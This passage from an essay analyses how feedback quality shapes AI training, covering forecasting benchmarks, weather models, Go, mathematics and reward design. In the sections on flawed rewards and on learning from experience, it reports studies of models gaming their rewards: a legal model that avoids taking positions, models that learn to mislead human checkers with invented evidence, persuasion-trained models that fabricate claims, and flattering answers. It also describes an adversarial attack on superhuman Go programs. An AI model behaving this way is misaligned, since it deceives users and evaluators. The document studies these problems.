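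The objection is right, and calling a whole domain wicked could discourage people from fixing feedback that they could fix. But Commoncog goes too far in suggesting that a domain's wickedness doesn't matter because anyone can build a kinder learning environment with effort. The essay's example is investors who keep journals of their decisions. A journal prevents them from misremembering what they predicted, but it can't make prices more predictable, and most investors who keep one honestly will mainly learn that they have no advantage.

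## Applying the same checks to AI training

An investor has to learn from whatever the market does, but the developers of an AI model choose which cases it practices on and what scores its answers. The table assesses six common training signals using the checks from the earlier sections: how predictable the outcomes are, where the feedback comes from, how long it takes to arrive, and how well the training cases match the later ones.

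| Training signal | Predictability | Source of feedback | Delay | Match with later use | Likely effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play and simulators | High where fixed rules decide the result | The rules or the simulator | Seconds or minutes | Exact in board games, otherwise as good as the simulator | Large gains inside the game or simulator |
| Archives of recorded outcomes | From high (tomorrow's rain) to very low (share prices) | What happened, if someone recorded it | None, because the wait is over | Good if the world hasn't changed and no answers leak | Gains up to the limit of predictability |
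| Verifiable rewards in mathematics and code | High | Proof checkers, answer keys, software tests | Seconds to hours | Good for similar problems, weaker for qualities no check covers | Large gains on whatever the check measures |
| Imitation of human text | Moderate | What people wrote | None | Good for writing like an expert, weaker where experts are wrong | Fewer random errors, but the same shared ones |
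| Preference feedback | Depends on the question | How good an answer looks to a rater | Seconds or minutes | Poor where raters can't tell right from wrong | Higher approval, and more accuracy only where raters can check |
| AI judges with written criteria | Depends on the question | How well an answer seems to meet the criteria | Seconds | Poor where a bad answer can meet them | Higher scores, and more accuracy only where the criteria require it |

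In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, and the rules determine who won. A chess program plays the same game in a tournament as in training, so its training matches the task exactly. But a robot trained in a simulator may encounter kinds of friction that the programmers left out.

Training on archived records removes the delay in feedback, because a model can learn immediately from outcomes that took five years to arrive. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, uses hospital records this way, training a model to predict events that appear later in a patient's notes. But archives still lack outcomes that nobody could observe. Bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so a model trained on them gets no more feedback about those defendants than the judges did.

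A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. Most of Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated because they left out the psychologists' random errors. Training on text from many writers can average out random errors in the same way, but it doesn't remove errors that most of the writers share.

Raters who give preference feedback see an answer but usually not its consequences. They may also dislike accurate answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated their satisfaction with an objective assistant at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. Using such ratings as rewards would train the model to be less objective.

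AI judges are cheaper than human raters but can have stronger biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Criteria that describe how a good answer looks cause another problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model rewarded for surface features of its writing. After training, it used more citations and jargon and avoided taking a position, but its answers weren't correct any more often. The reward didn't penalize avoiding the question, so never taking a position was the best strategy.

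### What differs between a model and a human learner

A model can train on far more cases than a person can. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 52,000 forecasting questions. The average participant in the Good Judgment Project answered 48 questions in a year, and at that pace would need more than 1,000 years to answer as many.

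With so many cases, bad feedback soon becomes the main thing left to fix, as in the invented example from the first section.

More cases also make weak cues usable. Suppose a cue correlates 0.05 with the outcome. In 100 cases, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1, so nobody could notice the cue. A correlation of 0.05 stands out from chance only after about 1,600 cases, and a manager who hires 20 people a year would need 80 years to see that many. A model can learn hundreds of such cues, and fatigue and boredom don't affect how it applies them. Language models are not perfectly consistent, because their output is usually partly random, but developers can reduce the inconsistency by averaging several answers to the same question.

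A model can also practice by forecasting past events it hasn't seen. If its training text ends in 2024, it can forecast 2025 and be scored immediately, while people who lived through 2025 can't forget what happened. Testing a forecaster this way is called backtesting.

### Leaked answers

Backtests work only if the model has no access to the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that the model's original training text may contain them. Searches limited to articles from before a cutoff date can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, after the cutoff.

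Even the wording of a question can reveal part of the outcome. One of Chandak and colleagues' questions was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. Anyone given this question a month earlier would have learned from it that the prime minister was about to be replaced.

Leaked answers inflate test scores, and a model trained on them learns to look for hints that won't be there when it forecasts the future. In Hogarth's terms, the learning and target settings don't match. More than 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer outright. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

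The safest method is to train on questions that nobody can answer yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) did this for eight days, rewarding the model as events resolved, and the model's forecasts generally improved. However, this method brings back the delay between forecast and feedback, so it suits questions about next week better than questions about 2030.

### Training a model on resolved questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the simplest reward for yes-or-no questions, the negative Brier score. Chandak and colleagues wanted a model that could also answer questions such as "who?" and "where?" without a list of options. Their method had four steps.

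1. **Write the questions.** One language model wrote three questions from each of some 248,000 news articles. Another rejected unclear ones, chose the best from each article and removed hints. After further filters, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained.
2. **Provide evidence.** The model being trained received up to five short passages from news articles, none published less than a month before the question's resolution date.
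3. **Forecast.** The model reasoned about the question, then gave its best answer and the probability, q, that the answer was right.
4. **Score and adjust.** A small language model checked the answer against the recorded one. The model made several attempts at each question, and the training procedure made attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward was:

if the answer is right: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]

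if the answer is wrong: −q²

A right answer with a stated probability of q = 0.7 scores 1 + 0.91 = 1.91, while a wrong one scores −0.49. The extra point for a right answer doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating the probability it believes.

The extra point matters on hard questions. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. Without the extra point, giving that guess with a stated probability of 10 percent earns 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. With the extra point, the same answer earns 0.11. A model trained without the extra point answered "Unknown" to about 40 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent for a model trained with it. Rewarding only right answers also failed, because the stated probabilities became so poor that always stating a probability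 of zero would have scored better.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on 302 later questions from news outlets they had not used in training. Their model had a better Brier score than one with 15 times as many parameters. When they trained a different model on increasingly large sets, its scores kept improving, so it still had error that training could reduce.

The method worked less well when the model had to find its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a larger model, then let that model search the news itself. The model searched less than before training, and its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though the difference could be chance. (These scores add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, and giving all answers equal chances scored 0.771.) The model had been trained with evidence supplied but now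 had to find its own, which is another mismatch between settings.

Ye and colleagues therefore trained their model to search as well as forecast. It forecast 1,028 events at several dates each and received a reward for every forecast. Its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). When it forecast each event only once, it reached 0.668. To find the source of the gain, they gave different models the same articles. Most of the gain (about 0.06) came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and little (about 0.01) came from finding better articles.

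They also found a flaw that occurs even when the outcomes are accurate. A common training procedure divides rewards by how much they vary among attempts at the same question. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.8. The forecasts' Brier scores differ about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the relative weight of cases where the event happens by about four, which pushes the forecast toward 94 percent. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the procedure made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

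### More training on a flawed reward

A model that trains on a flawed reward gets better at exploiting the flaw. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment from 2023 in which the quality of a model's answers rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point.

Some errors in a reward are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the best answers still come first. Errors do harm when they favor some answers over others, because training will push the model toward the favored answers.

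Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on 1,319 grade-school math problems. A model wrote answers and judged them without an answer key. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the answers it rejected less likely. Zhou measured the model's true accuracy against a hidden answer key.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
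| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |

When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's approval did not become inflated, so the problem came from the judge's feedback. A panel of three other judge models, each from a different developer, also accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

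Zhou had made the model answer without step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When allowed to reason, the model got most problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model usually fails.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted only 1 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when Zhou merely told it to work the problem out again. But this judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems itself. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found that answering first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13 percent.

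People can be persuaded in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers about long passages of text. People accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before the model's preference training and 65 percent after it, although the model was hardly more accurate. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

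Much of the flattery in AI models may come from imitating example answers rather than from preference feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models already showed at least 92 percent of their final flattery after the previous stage, in which they learned to imitate example answers.

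*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a conflicting study of 17 models, which found that training meant to make models helpful and safe increased flattery. Yang and colleagues' result may not hold for larger models, but it is a good reason to check the example answers as well as the ratings, since a model that imitates flattering examples will flatter even if its later feedback is good.

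### Does AI progress follow ease of verification?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks whose solutions are easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many can be checked at once
- the check closely tracks quality
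- solutions can be ranked from better to worse

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Sudoku is easy to verify because a solution takes only moments to check, even though it takes a long time to find. A new diet is harder to verify, since it takes a moment to propose but years to test.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few results on tasks that are hard to verify, just as the personnel manager had none for low scorers. The existing results show that AI does well on verifiable tasks, but they provide much less evidence about how badly it does on the rest.

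A more serious objection is that the five properties leave out predictability. Lottery forecasts have all five, because a computer can quickly check millions of tickets against the winning numbers and rank them by how many match. But the winning numbers are unpredictable, so training would not help. Wei avoids this problem by limiting his prediction to solvable tasks, but finding out whether a task is solvable is often the hardest part, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed.

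Checks can also measure the wrong thing. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because human evaluators tended to write similar tests. After training, the share of its programs that people approved rose by 14 percentage points, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct.

However, AI may be able to learn more than ease of verification suggests. *rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, observes that people can often check parts of a problem when they can't check the whole, and that an AI system could build such checks itself. Wei's argument is a convincing account of feedback, but feedback is only one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, and the argument needs the other too.

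### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. They object that human raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its effects. A model can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their judgment limits its performance. Silver and Sutton would rather reward a health assistant based on its user's sleep and heart rate than on whether an expert likes its advice. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more while working with a proof checker.

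The paper is right that raters impose a limit, but that limit may be higher than it suggests. As Wei's sudoku example shows, people can recognize solutions they couldn't have found. Preference feedback can therefore train a model to outperform its raters, up to the point where they no longer recognize the better answer.

The strongest objection is that real outcomes can also teach the wrong lesson. The typhoid physician learned from patients who really did fall ill. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI. Researchers rewarded models for how far they changed a listener's beliefs, and the models became more persuasive, partly by making things up. In one test with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

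Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong and propose letting users correct them, for example by reporting how satisfied they are. This would catch harm that users notice. But it makes the whole system depend on preference feedback again, and a user persuaded by an invented claim may be satisfied. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees the corrections will work.

Learning from experience can also be slow. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that take time, and they welcome this because it may slow AI's self-improvement. The delay also limits their argument, because a model that has to act and wait five years for an outcome gets feedback no sooner than a person does. It can act in many places at once, but it still has to wait five years before it can use the results of one round to improve the next.

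## Testing the checks on AI in games, weather and mathematics

Games, weather forecasts and mathematical proofs can be judged without the five-year wait. A chess game ends within hours, a forecast for tomorrow can be compared with the actual weather a day later, and a computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone writes it. If the checks are right, training should have made AI superhuman in these domains. It mostly has, but the same systems do badly on certain kinds of cases, and the checks should explain those failures too.

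### Chess and Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. For each position, its neural network assigned a probability to every legal move and estimated who would win.

1. In each position, the program tried out possible continuations, mostly ones that began with moves the network rated highly.
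2. It chose a move according to how those continuations turned out, which gave better moves than the network's first suggestions.
3. It played both sides this way until the game ended and the rules determined the result.
4. The training procedure adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices in step 2 and its estimate of the winner closer to the real result.

The improved network guided the next games. Within 24 hours AlphaZero went from random moves to a superhuman level in all three games and beat a world-champion program in each. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the chess training at about 44 million games in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

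Chess programs have improved since then. Rating lists put the strongest, such as Stockfish, at around 3600, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, peaked at 2882. If both ratings were on the same scale, a gap of 700 points would mean Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. The scales aren't quite the same, because programs are rated on games against other programs, but nobody expects a person to win a match against a top program now.

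Superhuman Go programs can still lose to opponents that play strangely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million continuations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do it without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

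KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the new version and found that a retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against it. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but another attacker still won 56 percent, even though KataGo now searched 16 times as many continuations per move. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

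Self-play and real games have the same rules but different opponents, so the match between them is not fully exact, as the table in the previous section listed it. KataGo learned mainly from games against copies of itself, which rarely steer toward these rings, so it would learn little about them from millions more such games. This difference hardly matters against ordinary opponents but matters a great deal against one looking for a weakness.

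### Everyday weather

Weather services have long relied on physics-based models, which use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. AI models learn to forecast from reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather. Weather services produce this data by combining old readings from stations, balloons and satellites with a modern physics model that fills the gaps between observations.

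Most AI weather models learn from the ERA5 reanalysis, typically from the years 1979 to 2017. In a common setup, the model receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather six hours ahead, and training adjusts the model to reduce the error. With four snapshots a day, those 39 years provide about 57,000 practice forecasts for the whole planet. A person who made one local forecast a day would make about 14,000 in the same period.

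The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of model. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, compares them at medium range, roughly three to ten days ahead. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, also compares wave forecasts from the newest versions.

| What the models forecast | AI model compared with physics-based model |
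|---|---|
| Most measures of the atmosphere, including temperature and wind | Errors typically 5–15% smaller |
| Precipitation | About 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Wave height | Errors about 10% smaller |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Errors substantially smaller |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Errors generally larger, because forecasts are too weak |

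These gains are over other computer models, not human forecasters. But forecasters rely heavily on physics-based models, so beating those models is a demanding test.

The AI models still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system, so a change to that system can make their forecasts worse. When ECMWF changed how it estimates the current weather, the first version of its AI model made temperature errors up to 20 percent larger, enough to eliminate its usual advantage. Clare and colleagues report that further training on about six months of the new data removed nearly all of the added error. Some remained in the Arctic, probably because the new data included little winter sea ice.

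In a presentation, ECMWF (2026) describes how an earlier change in soil moisture estimates led the model to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. The model had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall, which had done no visible harm until then. ECMWF corrected the estimates and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight. Training on decades of reanalysis data had not removed the link, presumably because wet soil and rain so often occur together.

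### Record-breaking weather

A weather record lies outside what a place has experienced before, so it is a natural test of a model that learns from the past. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model over all days, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

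Part of the explanation is that these AI models give a single number and learn to minimize squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 39°C, so the model doesn't predict a record even though the chance of one is 50 percent. A single run of a physics-based model would simulate one possible outcome, so it would show a record about half the time.

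Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred can favor a model that predicts overly extreme values, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared the scoring methods. The physics-based model tended to win when the score covered only actual records, while AI models generally won on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. One of the scores that favored AI isn't neutral either, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as much as a similar miss.

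A fairer comparison uses probabilities from each model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) takes these from ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts for the same moment. The share of forecasts above the old record gives the probability of a new one. In forecasts of record heat in 2022 made three days ahead, two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had Brier scores 24 and 21 percent better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

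ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather differ on which heat records occurred in 2022. Counting each grid point and time separately, ERA5 contains 622,799 records and the operational estimate contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues had scored the forecasts against the operational estimate, which these AI models had trained on. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

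The researchers then checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10 percent better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen was 7 percent better. I would trust this comparison most.

They come closest to an independent record of what happened. The advantage is still limited evidence, because it was measured for only one year and only for heat.

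Tropical cyclones are a clearer example of what happens when training lacks the right cases. In *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, Sun describes an experiment in which researchers removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from a model's training data. The model remained about as accurate on global weather, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins.

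Models trained on strong storms still tend to underestimate their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. ERA5 itself understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would make the same mistake, and training on more years of it wouldn't help.

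Better feedback improved AI forecasts of tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as atmospheric data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. The model used far coarser atmospheric data than regional models do, so the coarse data already contained much of the information needed to forecast intensity.

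### Mathematics and code

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best score was about 5 percent at the launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

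OpenAI, which makes these models, funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those Epoch had withheld. If leaked answers had inflated the scores, the model would have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

AI has also settled questions that no one had been able to answer. One was about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must grow exponentially with *n*, whatever method is used. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential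 Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

Many earlier results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only imitated what experts wrote would have learned to assume it too. A proof checker does not rely on expert opinion. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and results already proved by fixed rules of logic, then accepts the proof or identifies a step that fails. A model can have millions of attempts checked this way, without raters who might believe a persuasive but wrong argument.

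The proof checker's verdict applies only to the statement as written in the formal language. If someone translates the original question wrongly, a flawless proof will answer a different question. Pass-or-fail feedback also helps little when every attempt at a problem fails, because training has no successful attempt to reinforce, so a model needs to practice on easier problems first.

Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only some of the situations a program may face. Recorded outcomes can supplement them. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for one of ECMWF's AI models, which underestimates cyclone winds. Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built the whole system in a few hours from a small number of prompts by one scientist. The researchers compared the corrected forecasts with real storms and found that the forecasts were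 competitive with the best operational ones.

### Which problems are worth solving

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They thought AI companies were harming the field by using famous problems as a benchmark. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) likewise describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

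A proof checker can't help identify which mathematical questions are important. It accepts any correct proof, whether of a famous conjecture or of the sum of two 40-digit numbers. People had judged the 3-SAT question important before any AI worked on it.

Feedback on which mathematical problems are worth solving is slow and ambiguous. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries, then became the basis of much modern cryptography. Mathematicians can rate a question's promise sooner, but their ratings are preference feedback, and a model trained on them might learn to propose questions that merely sound deep. Success at proving theorems is therefore poor evidence that AI chooses problems well, although this doesn't show that it chooses them badly.

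### Why these were easy tests

Chess can't count as a successful prediction, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997, before Hogarth had introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked". Mathematics is better evidence, because Wei published his argument about easily verified tasks in 2025, before most of the rise in Tier 4 scores.

Games, everyday weather and formal proofs combine good feedback with outcomes that are predictable or follow from fixed rules, so AI's success in them can't show how much each condition matters. Its failures are more informative because they allow a comparison of good and bad feedback within a single domain. AI models located cyclones well but learned from data that understated their winds, and KataGo beat ordinary opponents but had rarely faced the ring attack. Better data largely fixed the problem with cyclone winds but only partly fixed KataGo's weakness.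 These comparisons support the check on feedback, but they offer little evidence about domains where outcomes are hard to predict.

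## Testing the checks on AI in political forecasting, markets and clinical prediction

Elections, share prices and the course of an illness depend on many things that nobody can observe in advance, so by these checks, training should improve AI less here than in chess or mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

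They argue that computers beat people at chess because of human limitations, while most of the error in political forecasting comes from chance. If so, trained people, especially teams with simple software, would already have almost no learnable error left, and no amount of training could give AI much of a lead.

In their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how large a lead would be meaningful. The prediction also covers only comparisons with trained people. Simple formulas beat the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, so an AI system could beat such experts without refuting the prediction. Testing it requires comparing the system with superforecasters or similar professionals.

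### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions" about published statistics, such as whether a share price will be higher on a later date. The other half are "market questions" taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

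ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty and reports them as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A higher index is better. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gave these scores in October. The last column converts them back to Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50 percent | 50 | 0.25 |
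| Standard language models | over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |

Harford points out that even the superforecasters are closer to guessing than to perfection. That doesn't show how much they could improve, because a perfect score would require knowing things that nobody can know.

AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time.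 For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent.

These figures show no clear difference between the best systems and the superforecasters. That doesn't establish that the two are equal, though the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Parity came sooner than most people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, contrasts two earlier guesses about when AI would match top forecasters. The election analyst Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

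### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating.

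Good Judgment also thinks many questions are too easy to look up. The market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These are closer to dataset questions than to the unfamiliar political situations clients ask about. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the types of dataset question are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters couldn't.

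Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters in the February survey raised the problem of repeated attempts. If developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the main point about the baseline and warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have been resolved, so luck could have a large effect on the results.

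The difference in questions may matter less than it seems. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the superforecasters' market questions included an unusual share of close calls or near-certainties. Correcting for the mix changed their Brier score by only 0.0006. This check can't detect every difference between the two sets of questions, and it doesn't measure how much better the superforecasters would have done in teams.

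A new human baseline would settle much of this dispute. The institute planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts and real decision makers choose the questions.

### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

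ForecastBench gives every forecaster a recent market price with each market question, so a system can get a respectable score by repeating the price. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by always submitting the price shown. The table compares that score with others on market questions in August 2026.

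| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models, which lack search and other tools, barely beat guessing when they weren't given the market price. They did much better when they were given it, but would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast.

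Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the price shown. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price. That test is harder than the description suggests, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the question and more accurate.

Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat the newer price. Each result alone would be unlikely to arise by chance, but neither remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Dominus argues that it is fair to consider these two separately because others had singled them out before the analysis.

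*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that beat a simple formula on 400 past questions. The system keeps a running summary of the evidence and a current probability, and updates both after each search. The formula used the market price for market questions and the historical frequency for dataset questions. The system scored 73.3 overall and the formula 69.9. On market questions alone, the system led by 2.3 points, which could be chance, so the clear gain came from the dataset questions.

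The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions with the market's and found them equally accurate. Good Judgment notes that the system's explanations cited market-based trackers as a starting point. A forecaster that starts from the market price and trusts it will rarely end up far from it. Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

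The market price isn't the limit of predictability either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races, taken the day before the election. The superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101. Good Judgment calculated these scores before Alaska had finished counting, but the superforecasters' lead would hold whoever won there.

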